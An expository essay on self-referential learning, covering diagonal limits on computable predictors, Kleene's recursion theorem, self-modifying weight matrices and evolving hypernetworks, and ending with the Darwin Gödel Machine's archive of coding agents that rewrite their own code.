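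Putnam thought that scientists avoid the problem because they can test hypotheses as people propose them and use the earliest proposal that the data have not refuted. This method settles on any true computable hypothesis that somebody eventually proposes. Sterkenburg, building on an objection by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, replies that the method's success depends on the proposals. No program can list all the hypotheses that always give an answer without also listing some that do not, so the source of a complete list could not be computable. With access to the same source, a mixture of hypotheses would do just as well. Case (2011), in *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality*, argues that communities of scientists have computable expected behaviour. If so, the limits on computable learners also apply to science.

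### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, strengthens Putnam's result by showing that every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A program for that sequence needs only the predictor's code and a few lines that output the opposite of each prediction, so the sequence is about as simple as the predictor. A predictor that eventually predicts correctly on every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore take about n bits to describe.

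Legg also constructs a predictor that needs only slightly more than that. It has one number built in, h, which is the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all these programs in parallel until h of them have printed far enough, then follows the first one that matches the data. Without h, it could not determine when to stop running the rest, which is the halting problem again. Writing h down takes roughly n bits. A designer who wants a learner that will never need correcting on any pattern of up to a million bits must therefore put about a million bits into it beforehand.

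Mathematicians also cannot find such predictors by proof once n is large. A short program could search all proofs in a formal theory for one showing that a particular predictor covers every sequence up to n bits. Apart from a fixed part, this program needs only enough bits to write down n, which is about 10 when n is 1,000. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor, which is impossible because such predictors have no short description. Legg estimates that reasonable theories stop having such proofs at an n of around 1,000. Powerful predictors exist beyond that point, but the theory cannot prove that any particular predictor is one of them.

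These results matter less in practice, because the sequences that predictors fail to learn take extraordinarily long to compute. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit eventually takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits so far. After 20 bits, this means running about two million programs for about two million steps each. Any sequence this predictor fails to learn must be slower to compute than the 2ⁿ limit allows.

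Computable learners can also learn more under a looser standard of success. Case describes learners that read a function's values one by one and must eventually settle on a program for it. Allowing the final program to be wrong on one input makes new classes of functions learnable, and each additional error allowed adds more. These gains depend on errors where the program runs forever without answering, and no general test can find those inputs.

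### The price of the escape

Putnam's construction does not work against M because M is not computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by combining the construction with the error bound. If a program computed M, then a program of some length ℓ would compute the sequence on which M fails. The probability M assigns to that sequence would at least halve with each bit, but the bound allows this only ℓ times.

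A program can still approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever a program of ℓ bits finishes printing x. The total rises towards M(x) and never passes it. A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as they grow. The ratio converges to the right value, but there is no way to tell when it is close, which makes M's predictions only limit-computable. Leike and Hutter show that no program can approximate these predictions from below.

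M therefore lies outside its own hypothesis class of computable environments, which is a problem for agents that must predict others like themselves. In 1970, Leonid Levin suggested a wider class that includes every distribution a program can approximate from below, even if some of the programs in the class stop printing partway through. M belongs to this class, so in that sense it is one of its own hypotheses. Diagonal arguments fail here, as they do for programs that may run forever, because there may be no output to reverse.

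Sterkenburg finds a flaw in this solution. A learner has to make predictions, and M's predictions are ratios, which fall outside Levin's class. M should therefore be compared with all limit-computable predictors, and there Putnam's argument applies again. For every limit-computable predictor, there is a limit-computable sequence that it never learns. The same is true at each later stage in the series of halting problems, so Sterkenburg concludes that no universal learning machine is possible at any of them. The objection refutes the claim that M is the best method of its kind, but M's error bound for computable sequences still holds.

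Anything that people can run is a computable approximation, and Putnam's construction applies to every one. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations do not always converge with one another, so they do not provide the universal prior the theory was meant to provide, though they may still predict well. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes training neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs, with each program as one task in ordinary metalearning. If a network can represent the solution and training can find it, the network converges to a computable version of M. People still have to choose the machine that runs the programs and the length of the sequences.

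## How a program can contain a description of itself

No program can be the universal learner, so a designer who does not want to fix the top level by hand has to use self-reference. This requires a machine that contains a description of itself. An old objection is that such a description could never be complete, because it would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on forever.

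In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, the philosopher Josiah Royce imagines a perfect map of England, drawn on a levelled piece of English ground and showing every detail of the country's surface. The map is one of those details, so it has to include a picture of itself, and that picture has to include another. If England were 500 km long and the map 500 m, the map's picture of itself would be 50 cm long and the next one half a millimetre. The pictures shrink toward a single point. If there were a last one, the map would be incomplete.

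Royce did not think this made the map absurd. He used it to explain the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of infinity, under which a collection is infinite if its members can be matched one to one with those of a part of itself. The whole numbers, for example, can be matched with the even numbers. A finite collection has no such match, since any part of it has fewer members than the whole. A program is a finite text, so no part of it can copy the whole character by character, and the objection holds for descriptions of that kind. But a description can specify a text exactly without copying it, as the words "a million zeros" specify a text of a million characters.

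### A program that prints itself

This program, in the language Python, prints its own text:

```
a = 'print("a =", repr(a)); print(a)'
print("a =", repr(a)); print(a)
```

Line 1 stores text under the name `a`. The stored text is an exact copy of line 2, which consists of two commands. The first command reproduces line 1 by printing "a =" and then the stored text in quotation marks, which `repr` adds. The second reproduces line 2 by printing the stored text without quotation marks.

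This program uses the same text twice, whereas Royce's map needs another map. The stored text describes only line 2, and line 2 rebuilds line 1 by putting quotation marks around the stored text. The two lines have 68 characters and the stored text has 31, so the program contains a complete description of itself without containing a full copy. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) builds a self-printing machine from two such parts, Alice and Bob, one of which ignores its input and prints a description of the other.

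Case illustrates the idea with a robot that has a transparent front and faces a mirror and a writing board. The robot can read its complete program in the mirror and copy it onto the board for use in calculations. Case points out on his web page *Machine Self-Reference* that the copy is outside the robot, so no infinite regress arises. A program without a mirror can obtain a copy of itself in a way that resembles how single-celled organisms reproduce. Like the program, a cell uses one text twice, following its DNA as instructions and copying it for its offspring.

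### Kleene's recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can combine self-description with any other task. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, states the recursion theorem as follows. For any program A that takes two inputs, there is a program R that takes one, such that for every input w

R on w behaves like A on (the text of R, w)

A can be any program that processes a description, and R applies A to R's own description. For example, suppose A takes a text and a number and outputs whether the text is longer than that number of characters. R then takes a number and outputs whether R's own text is longer than that.

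To construct R, start with a program F that takes any program text M and writes out a new program:

"On input w: run M on the text of M and call the output r. Then run A on r and w."

F only writes these instructions and does not follow them, so it always halts. Since F has a text too, it can take its own text as input. Let R be the program that F writes in that case:

"On input w: run F on the text of F and call the output r. Then run A on r and w."

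By definition, R is the program F writes when given F's own text. So r is the text of R, and R then runs A on its own text and w, which completes the proof. As in the Python program, one text appears twice, here F's text as both a program to run and the input to that program.

Kleene worked with numbers that stand for programs. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, notes that the theorem's statement and proof took up two lines of a short paper. Let A be any computable function of two inputs, and let S(e, y) be the number of the program obtained by fixing the first input of program e at y. Let e be a program that computes A(S(t, t), x) on inputs t and x, and let z = S(e, e). On input x, program z runs program e on e and x, so it computes A(S(e, e), x), which is A(z, x). When students asked Kleene how he found the proof, he answered, perhaps jokingly, that he had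 "fiddled around" with S.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that the theorem lets a program access its own code even if neither the programming language nor the operating system provides a command for doing so.

Hartley Rogers later proved an equivalent theorem about fixed points. For every computable function f that turns program texts into program texts, some program R behaves the same as f(R). Kleene's theorem lets us write R as a program that applies f to its own text and runs the result. This is close to the fixed point needed to equate order k with order k+1, although R and f(R) only have to behave the same and can have different texts.

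Such a program may be useless. For example, if f changes every program so that it outputs one more than before, R can never output anything, because no number equals itself plus one. Whenever the step from one order of learning to the next is computable, the theorem guarantees that there is a program whose behaviour the step leaves unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that this program learns.

Raymond Smullyan extended the theorem to two programs that can each use the text of both. A learner and a program that improves it could therefore each contain a description of the other and work on it.

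### What a program can do with its own text

A program's "self-knowledge" can mean at least four things: having its own text, running that text, correctly predicting the result, or having good evidence that the text does its job well. Kleene's theorem gives the program its text and lets the program run it.

Fenner gives a program R that runs its own text to compute factorials. The factorial of a number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it. On input 0, R outputs 1. On any other input n, it runs its own text on n − 1 and multiplies the result by n. On input 3, R starts a run on 2, which starts a run on 1, which starts a run on 0. The run on 0 outputs 1, and the runs on 1, 2 and 3 then output 1, 2 and 6. R halts because each new run has a smaller input and the run on 0 doesn't start another.

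Suppose a program simulates itself on the same input to find out what it will do before it acts. The simulated copy also starts by simulating itself, and so does the copy inside that one, so none of them gets past the simulation. In one of Fenner's exercises, a program is supposed to accept its input if the simulation rejects it, and reject it if the simulation accepts it. This causes no contradiction, because the program runs forever and never accepts or rejects.

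Counting steps also shows that the program never finishes. If it finished after T steps, simulating every step would take at least T steps, and acting on the result would take at least one more. So T would have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible.

A time limit stops the endless loop but does not produce the forecast. If a program simulates itself for 1,000 steps and then chooses between left and right, the simulated copy will still be running its own simulation when time runs out. The program might get an answer by analysing its own code instead of running it. This is easy if the last line prints "left" in every case, but any general method is limited in how far it can forecast its own output.

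A program can have access to its own text without that text being good, even by a standard as simple as length. Call a program minimal if no shorter program does the same job. Fenner proves that no program can list infinitely many minimal programs and nothing else. If one could, we could write a program R that searches the list for a program longer than R itself, then does whatever that program does. R would do the same job with a shorter text, so the listed program would not be minimal. It follows that no general test can determine whether a program is minimal. The proof depends on R's access to its own text. Logic places further limits on judging whether one's own reasoning is reliable.

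### A machine that rewrites its own rules

Kleene's R reads its own text but does not change it. Francisco Arjonilla has proposed a self-referential Turing machine that can do both. An ordinary Turing machine cannot change its table of rules, but Arjonilla's machine has the table on its tape, so it can overwrite the rules it is following.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the tape holds a total, which starts at 0, and two rules that the machine carries out in turn, over and over:

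1. Add 1 to the total.
2. Add 1 to the number in each rule, including this one.

After one pass, the total is 1 and the 1 in each rule has become a 2. After the second pass, the total is 3 and the number in each rule is 4. After the third, the total is 7 and the number in each rule is 8.

If the total counts as the world, the rule that changes it is of order 1. The other rule changes that rule, so it is of order 2. It also changes itself, so it is also of order 3, and since the changed rule then changes itself again, it belongs to every later order too. Order k equals order k+1 in this sense, because the same piece of text makes the change and is changed. The step size that served as its own step size worked the same way.

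This does not lead to a contradiction, because the process runs in time, as Bateson said of computers. The machine applies each rule as it currently stands and uses the new version only on the next pass.

The mechanism that carries out the rules stays fixed. Something has to find the next rule, do what "add" means and return to the top of the list. Turing's universal machine already works this way, except that it keeps the rules it follows apart from the symbols that those rules can change. Removing the separation leaves the universal machine's own table as it was. An ordinary program with two numbers, t and a, can do the same work as the example by repeating two instructions:

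t = t + a

a = a + a

The self-referential machine is therefore as coherent as any ordinary program, and it can compute no more than an ordinary program can. A designer could also put the interpreter on the tape, but something else would then have to run that interpreter. The series of interpreters ends in hardware, which needs no interpreter to run.

Access to its own rules also does not mean that the machine will improve them. If the second rule erased every rule on the tape, the machine would carry it out and then have no rules left to follow.

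### Separate levels and loops

In *There's no me in meta*, Perlis (2008) distinguishes hierarchical self-examination, in which one process examines a separate one, from "loopy" self-examination, in which the two processes are intertwined or identical. A tower of optimisers is hierarchical, and a rule that changes itself is loopy.

The logician Alfred Tarski proposed a hierarchy of languages in which each language can refer only to expressions in the ones before it. The hierarchy excludes the paradoxical sentence "This sentence is false", but it also excludes the harmless and true sentence "This sentence has five words". People discuss English in English without this restriction.

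Perlis worked on a reasoning system called active logic, which makes no distinction between reasoning and reasoning about reasoning. At each step, it checks what it inferred one step earlier. If it finds P and "if P then Q", it adds Q. If it finds both P and not-P, it records that a contradiction occurred at that time. This record is about the system's own reasoning, so a logician would assign it to a higher level than Q, but the same mechanism produces both.

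Perlis wanted a system that could decide an activity is taking too long and stop it, including the reasoning that led to the decision. By 2008 his group had not built one. Such a system might help limit the time metareasoning takes, since it would count its own running time as well as that of the work it monitors.

He also argues that nothing refers to itself unless an agent intends it to, so symbols in a formal system that happen to match do not count as self-reference. A robot that hears that robot 17 is leaking oil has to connect "robot 17" with itself to act sensibly, and the recursion theorem does not provide that connection. Fenner describes a program that accepts its own text and rejects all others. An identical program in another robot would give the same answers, so the text cannot show which robot has the leak, though a serial number or an oil sensor could.

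To close a hierarchy of learning, the process that makes changes must be able to read and alter its own description. It can do that whether or not the description refers to it in Perlis's sense, so closing the hierarchy does not depend on settling this dispute.

### Data that contain their own explanation

In Case's work on learning functions from their values, self-reference can also be in the data. The learner proposes a program after each value. Every program has a number, and by Kleene's theorem, a program can use its own number as one of its outputs. Some functions therefore have finitely many different values, the largest of which is the number of a program that computes the function.

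Suppose the values begin 5, 5, 812, 3 and never exceed 812. Program 812 then computes the function. A learner that always guesses the largest number so far will output 5 twice and then 812 forever, so it reaches a correct program with very little computation.

Along the way, this learner may guess program 5 even if that program's output contradicts values it has already seen. Case reports that no learner can learn this whole class if it never guesses a program whose output contradicts the known data. Forbidding such guesses therefore reduces what a machine can learn, even though the ban seems like common sense.

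In another class, each of a function's values, with finitely many exceptions, is the number of a program that computes the function, possibly a different program each time. A learner that guesses the latest value is therefore always right from some point on. Case and Leo Harrington proved that no learner can settle on a single program for every function in this class, even if that program is allowed to be wrong on finitely many inputs.

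A reader could object that these functions are artificial. Case expects natural examples to turn up, as they did for incompleteness, which Kurt Gödel first proved with a self-referential sentence. He has only that one precedent, so the results mainly show what is possible. *Machine Self-Reference* also mentions a result from James Royer's dissertation about the basic constructs from which programmers build programs. Neither self-reference nor "if–then–else" can be built from the other alone, but together they are enough to build every such construct.

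### Fitting a self-model into the world

A program's text can stay the same while it runs, but its memory changes at every step. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider an agent that is part of the world it tries to model. Royce's objection applies in full if the agent's model of the world is complete, because that model would include every detail of the agent, and the agent's model of itself would have to be as big as the agent.

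A machine with 10 bits of memory can be in 1,024 different states. If it reserves 4 of those bits for a description of its current state, they can take 16 values. Each value describes one state, so the description can be correct in at most 16 of the 1,024 states. Kleene's theorem is consistent with this limit because it shows how to construct a text that contains a short description of itself, but not that every text or every state of memory has one.

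A compact description can still determine a changing state exactly. A machine's program, its initial memory and a record of all its inputs together determine every later state. With enough spare memory, the machine could use them to reconstruct its exact state from an hour ago. But it cannot catch up with the present by rerunning every step, because its state keeps changing while it does so.

Demski and Garrabrant raise a similar possibility for the world as a whole. An agent smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. It could then be certain which universe it lives in but uncertain about most of what happens there.

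Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown physical state, and Case accepts that this limit applies to self-copies too. He adds that it matters little for computers, because a program's bits can be copied reliably and the copies last a very long time.

Readers discussed the size problem in comments on *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of part of the argument. One questioned the claim that an embedded agent can never hold an exact model of its environment, and asked what the claim assumed. The answer depends on whether "model" means a compact set of laws, which may fit inside the agent, or a full record of the current state, which does not. Another reader suggested that the agent could predict itself with a low-resolution simulation, much as people plan a conversation by imagining what a reasonable person would say.

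A rough simulation can finish before the program has to act, so the argument that T would have to be at least T + 1 does not apply to it, but its predictions may be wrong. A learner that modifies itself could use both kinds of description, editing its exact text and using a rough model to estimate what each edit would do.

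## Neural networks that change their own weights

A random edit to a program's text usually breaks the program, so it is difficult for a learner to improve itself by making small changes to its own text. A neural network is easier to edit because a slight change to one of its weights, the numbers assigned to each connection between its units, usually changes the output only slightly. Most attempts to build a self-referential learner have therefore used either neural networks or languages designed so that small changes make sense.

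In his thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Jürgen Schmidhuber took both routes. He argued that no small set of algorithms captures the essence of learning. A learner needs many strategies for different situations, and it should learn them because they are too complex to write by hand. Every problem then involves at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. Schmidhuber wanted to go beyond that first meta-level, and the only way he saw to do so was to apply some initial strategies to themselves so that better ones could evolve.

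Schmidhuber named two requirements. The system needs a representation that lets it inspect and change all its relevant parts, and evolutionary pressure has to force it to organise itself to suit its environment. That pressure is an outer rule, so the proposal included one from the start. He also built a simple self-referential language that could extend itself, and put it under pressure to organise. He conceded in the thesis that the results were "not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference". The computers available to him were too weak to make such cases likely in a reasonable time.

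### Weights with addresses

In an ordinary network, a fixed algorithm such as gradient descent changes the weights. Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, described a network that can also change them itself. It is recurrent, meaning that its activity at one step feeds into the next, and each of its connections has a binary address. Special units work with these addresses:

- Some output units give an address, and an input unit then receives the current weight at that address.
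- Other output units give a second address and an amount, and the weight at that address changes by that amount.
- Further input units receive the network's errors.

The connections that lead to these special units have addresses too, so the network can change how it changes its weights. A network with 1,000 connections needs only ten units to address any one of them, because ten binary digits can distinguish 1,024 connections. Having one output unit for each weight would not work. Schmidhuber (1993) points out in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* that each added unit would bring more connections, so there would always be more weights than units.

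Gradient descent still sets the initial weights, adjusting them to reduce the total error over a training sequence. During the sequence, the network may change its weights in any way it can compute. Schmidhuber wrote that "there is no way of making everything adaptive", since the system must always favour algorithms that lead to better evaluations. He also criticised his own method for discarding the weights the network had produced by the end of each sequence. He suggested testing them against the best earlier set and keeping them if they did better.

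The computation for each time step grows in proportion to n² log n, where n is the number of connections. Leaving constant factors aside, that is about 10 million operations for 1,000 connections and 20 trillion for a million. The error also has many local minima, which are settings that no small change can improve even though better settings exist elsewhere. Neither paper includes experiments, and Schmidhuber wanted to show that such networks were possible.

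### A matrix that programs itself

The modern version grew out of a different design from the same period. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an early example from 1991, in which a "slow" network learns by gradient descent to write the weights of a "fast" one as data arrive. The slow network's weights stay fixed after training. A third network could program the slow one, as Kazuki Irie and others had tried, but the top network's weights would still be fixed. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) write in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* that such a hierarchy "has no end". They merged all the levels into one weight matrix, W, that programs itself.

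For each input x, the matrix produces an output y, a key k, a query q and a number β. It then changes itself:

y, k, q, β = W φ(x)

v̄ = W φ(k)

v = W φ(q)

new W = W + σ(β) · (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and σ turns β into a learning rate between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of another to give a matrix of changes.

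Suppose x has two entries and y has one. The key and the query are as long as x, so W has six rows and two columns. To simplify the arithmetic, let φ replace the larger entry of a list with 1 and the other with 0. (The usual choice, softmax, comes close to this when the entries are far apart.) Multiplying W by φ(x) then gives one column of W, which is column 1 if x is (1, 0).

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 before | Column 2 after |
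|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Key, first entry | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Key, second entry | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Query, first entry | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Query, second entry | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| β | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Column 1 gives the output 4, the key (0, 5), the query (5, 0) and a β of 0. The key selects column 2 as the column to change, and the query selects column 1 as the column to copy from. Since σ(0) is one half, column 2 moves halfway towards column 1.

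This changes how the matrix responds to the input (0, 1), which picks column 2. Before the step, the matrix would have output 0 and moved column 1 towards column 2 by 88% of the difference. Now it will output 2 and move column 2 towards column 1 by 73% of the difference. One update changed the output, which columns the next change will use and how large that change will be. These belong to different orders of learning, but they are all set by entries in the same matrix.

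The equations also limit what the matrix can become, because each new column is a weighted sum of old columns and therefore of the initial ones. The initial matrix therefore matters a great deal. Its entries are the only numbers in the layer that gradient descent trains. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which uses the same kind of matrix, describes them as encoding the "seed self-modification algorithm".

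### The 2022 tests

Irie and colleagues compared the matrix with a model of the older design, which had separate slow and fast weights. In the image tests, both models had to sort images into five classes after seeing a few labelled examples. In the game test, each model learned six video games at the same time and then played new levels.

| Test | Separate slow and fast weights | Self-modifying matrix |
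|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters, one example per class | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Photographs, one example per class | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Photographs, five examples per class | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Photographs, after a sudden switch from characters | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Six video games, new levels (scaled score) | 18.6 | 20.0 |

Merging the levels of learning lowered performance only slightly on single tasks and improved it somewhat when the task changed partway through. In the games, the advantage was smaller than the variation between runs and sets of game levels. A more useful comparison is with the same model with self-modification switched off, which scored 15.3. The model scored 16.1 when the researchers cleared the weight changes at fixed intervals, so the changes seem to help only if they can build up over a whole game.

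Changed weights also store information about the game so far, so the benefit could come from memory. Irie and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by choosing games that do not require memory, and a standard network with memory scored only 15.7. They grant that the two effects are hard to separate completely. They also warn that the matrix's changes to itself are not guaranteed to keep serving the objective it was trained for.

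### Self-modification and memory

In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Louis Kirsch and Schmidhuber examined what self-modification requires and what it adds. They first observed that a network that updates all its variables must use some of them more than once. This can be shown with a diagram that links each old value to every new value that depends on it, assuming the links connect all the values. With three variables, there are three old values and three new ones, and connecting all six takes at least five links. If each old value had at most one link, there would be at most three links, so at least one old value must have more than one. The same argument works for any number of variables above one.

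The outer product meets this requirement. In the example above, v − v̄ has six entries and φ(k) has two, and these eight numbers determine the changes to all twelve weights because each is used in several multiplications. The 1993 network met the requirement by using the same few address units for every weight.

The second observation is that a network with fixed weights and a memory can do whatever a self-modifying network can. The proof constructs one:

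1. Store all the self-modifying network's variables in the memory, set to their initial values.
2. Choose fixed weights that make the second network compute one step of the first.
3. At each step, read the stored variables, compute the output and the updated variables, and store the updated ones.

Both networks then give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. A fixed network could store the twelve numbers of the example in its memory and apply the four equations to them. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) bases step 2 on the known result that recurrent networks can carry out any computation. The reverse also holds, since a network with fixed weights is a self-modifying network that leaves some of its variables unchanged.

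Like Lu's theorem about self-revising agents, this concerns only what networks can represent. Miconi's experiments with frozen connections suggest that one form may still be easier to train than the other.

Both kinds of network need initial values. The self-modifying one needs starting weights, and the other needs fixed weights and a starting memory. If gradient descent finds these values, making the network self-referential has not removed the human-designed top level.

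### More running time for better networks

To avoid gradient descent, Kirsch and Schmidhuber start from random weights and let the network make all the changes. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, decides only which versions of the network get to run:

1. Store a self-modifying network with random weights.
2. Pick a stored network at random, with better odds for those that have earned a higher average reward.
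3. Run it for 1,000 steps, during which it acts and changes its own weights.
4. Store the changed network, and return to step 2.

Randomness in the network's actions and environment makes runs of the same network end differently, so the store fills with a branching family of versions. To limit the store's size, the method divides the current range of performance into 100 bands and keeps the 100 most recent networks in each.

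Self-reference lets the network change weights that would otherwise keep their random initial values, because nothing else changes them. The 2022 paper concludes that the method requires fully self-referential networks, although it adds in a footnote that a network might still be able to learn with some values fixed at random. Kirsch later made the weaker claim that such networks are "well suited" to the method.

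The first test was a slot machine with two levers, one of which always paid 1 and the other 0. After about 40 self-modifications, the method found a network that always chose the paying lever. The comparison method, hill climbing, selected networks in the same way but changed them by adding random noise to their weights, and it did just as well.

In the second test, Cartpole, the network moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Averaged over five runs, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing and ended up balancing the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that the method selects good ways of self-modifying as well as good ways of acting.

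That is possible, but faster learning alone does not show it. Hill climbing used noise of a fixed strength, tuned beforehand, so a method that only adjusted the strength as it ran might have caught up. The outer product also changes many weights in a coordinated way, which could help from the first round even if the networks never got better at changing themselves. A direct test would compare how much the descendants of early and late networks improve over the same number of rounds.

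A third experiment gives clearer evidence of learning to learn. The rewarded lever changed at random times, and the networks could receive the reward as an input. The selected networks changed their choice in response to the reward. Networks without that input failed to adapt. Fitness monotonic execution therefore produced a learning procedure that nobody had written, though for a very simple problem.

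### Undoing changes that do not pay

Schmidhuber had used a different safeguard in the 1990s, the success-story algorithm. It follows a single learner through one continuous life and records when the learner changes itself. At certain times, the algorithm computes the average reward per step since the beginning and since each change that is still in force. *A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning* (2020) writes the requirement as a chain of inequalities:

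R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(c₁))/(t − c₁) < (R(t) − R(c₂))/(t − c₂) < …

R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the times of the changes. If the averages do not rise from each change to the next, the algorithm undoes recent changes until they do.

Suppose a learner earns a reward of 50 in its first 100 steps and then makes change A. It earns 100 in the next 100 steps, makes change B, and earns 70 in the 100 steps after that. Its average reward per step is 0.73 since the beginning, 0.85 since A and 0.70 since B. The average since B is lower than the average since A, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A because the average since A is higher than the average since the beginning.

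The average since A includes the time after B. A change that brings little reward at first can therefore survive if it leads to better changes before the next check. A learner needs this to improve how it improves. But the averages don't measure whether a change caused the reward that followed it, so a useless change can also survive if the environment becomes easier for some other reason.

*Goedel Machines* reports that learners of this kind solved a complex task in a partly observable environment solely by modifying themselves. The Gödel machine is stricter, making a change only after proving that the change is useful. Kirsch and Schmidhuber object that the success-story algorithm keeps a single history, so it explores slowly and is hard to spread across many processors, whereas fitness monotonic execution can extend many histories at once.

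### Is selection an optimiser?

Kirsch and Schmidhuber claim in the title of their 2022 paper to eliminate meta-optimisation, but they leave open whether their method is itself a minimal meta-optimiser. Their argument against calling it one is that an optimiser normally prescribes how to change a solution in response to feedback, while in their method the solutions change themselves.

The comparison with hill climbing weakens that argument. Hill climbing is an optimiser by any ordinary definition, and its random changes don't depend on feedback either. All its progress comes from selection, and in these experiments it used the same selection rule as fitness monotonic execution. If selection plus random changes is an optimiser, so is selection plus self-generated changes.

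The new method leaves the designer with less to decide, because no one has to specify what kinds of changes to try. But people still chose the reward, the length of each run, how strongly to favour better networks and the form of the self-modifying layers. None of the networks can alter these choices, so the store of networks as a whole still has a fixed meta-model.

Kirsch argues that the mechanism that ensures lasting improvement should be as simple as possible, since the system can never undo any bias the mechanism introduces. Simplifying this mechanism is a more modest aim than removing the top level, and the experiments support it better. He also reports that the system eventually stops improving and settles on a fixed solution, which he considers unsurprising in such simple environments.

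### Networks that produce their own offspring

In 2025, Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues took up the idea in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*. A hypernetwork is a network whose outputs are the weights of another network. Theirs has two output parts. One generates the weights of a controller that acts in the environment, and the other generates changes to a copy of the hypernetwork. Each parent hypernetwork makes two offspring this way, and the best performers become the next parents.

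A network meant to generate all its own weights has more weights than it can generate, as the 1993 design did. For example, a last layer that turns 32 numbers into 10,000 weights has 320,000 weights itself. Pedersen and colleagues give the last layer fixed random weights, so the network only has to generate changes for the rest.

The hypernetwork also controls how strongly its offspring vary. A lineage that reduced this variation to zero could never change again, so the researchers always add a small amount of noise. In one test, the population learned Cartpole. At generation 600, the researchers reversed the controls, so that the output for "left" moved the cart right, and at generation 1,000 they switched them back. Each time, the population returned to nearly its best performance within a few generations.

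A simpler task on a grid showed why it helps to keep several lineages. The network that performed best before the environment changed had no successful descendants, and the eventual winner came from a parallel branch. The success-story algorithm keeps only a single history, so it has no parallel branches to use.

### Self-modifying layers in language models

*Nested Learning*, which ranks levels by how often they update, also introduces a self-modifying language model called Hope. In a Transformer, the usual design for language models, fixed matrices turn each piece of text into a key, a value and a query. Hope replaces the key and value matrices with small networks that keep learning as the model reads, and similar networks set the learning rate and how quickly the model forgets. Each of these networks generates its own training targets. The network that sets the learning rate learns at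 the rate it sets, much like the step size that served as its own step size.

The matrix that produces the queries stays fixed while the model reads. Ordinary training across all the texts sets the initial state of every self-modifying network. *Nested Learning* treats this training as the slowest level, but people still choose its data, objective and optimiser.

The models compared below each have 760 million parameters. Titans is an earlier model with a memory that learns as the model processes text, but it does not modify its own learning process. Lower perplexity is better.

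| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 24.18 | 20.08 | 18.68 |
| Average accuracy on language and common-sense tests | 50.1% | 51.7% | 52.3% |

Hope's lead over Titans is modest, and self-modification may not account for all of it, because Hope also has a second memory system whose parts update at different speeds. In a separate test, the models had to find an identifier hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Hope succeeded 24.8% of the time, compared with 21.2% for Titans and 40.8% for a Transformer, which keeps the whole text available. The paper's experiments on learning new languages and categories in sequence used a variant of Hope with ordinary attention instead of the self-modifying part, so those results support the memory system but provide no evidence about self-modification.

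*VisionHOPE* (2026) applies only the self-modifying part to image recognition. Without constraints, its updates hindered stability, so the designers again had to supply a limit, in this case a scheme to control the step size. The crude self-referential step size had a similar weakness, because a rule that sets the size of its own changes can enlarge an error at every step.

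## Agents that rewrite their own code

Language models can now write working edits to programs, so researchers have returned to the other route in Schmidhuber's thesis, a learner made of program text. A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model instructions, runs its commands and stores its notes. An agent that can repair a software project can also work on its own code.

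*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites its own code. It tries each change and measures the result, whereas the Gödel machine it is named after must first prove that a change is useful.

### An archive of coding agents

The system starts with an archive that holds one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. It then repeats five steps:

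1. Pick a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chances and having many working children lowers them, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. Show a language model the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and ask for one general improvement.
3. Give the parent a description of that improvement as a programming task, to carry out on its own code.
4. Test the resulting child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
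5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

The language model never changes, so all the improvement comes from the code around it. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included a tool for viewing a few lines of a file at a time and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. They also helped a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the first agent's code and 59.5% with the best agent's.

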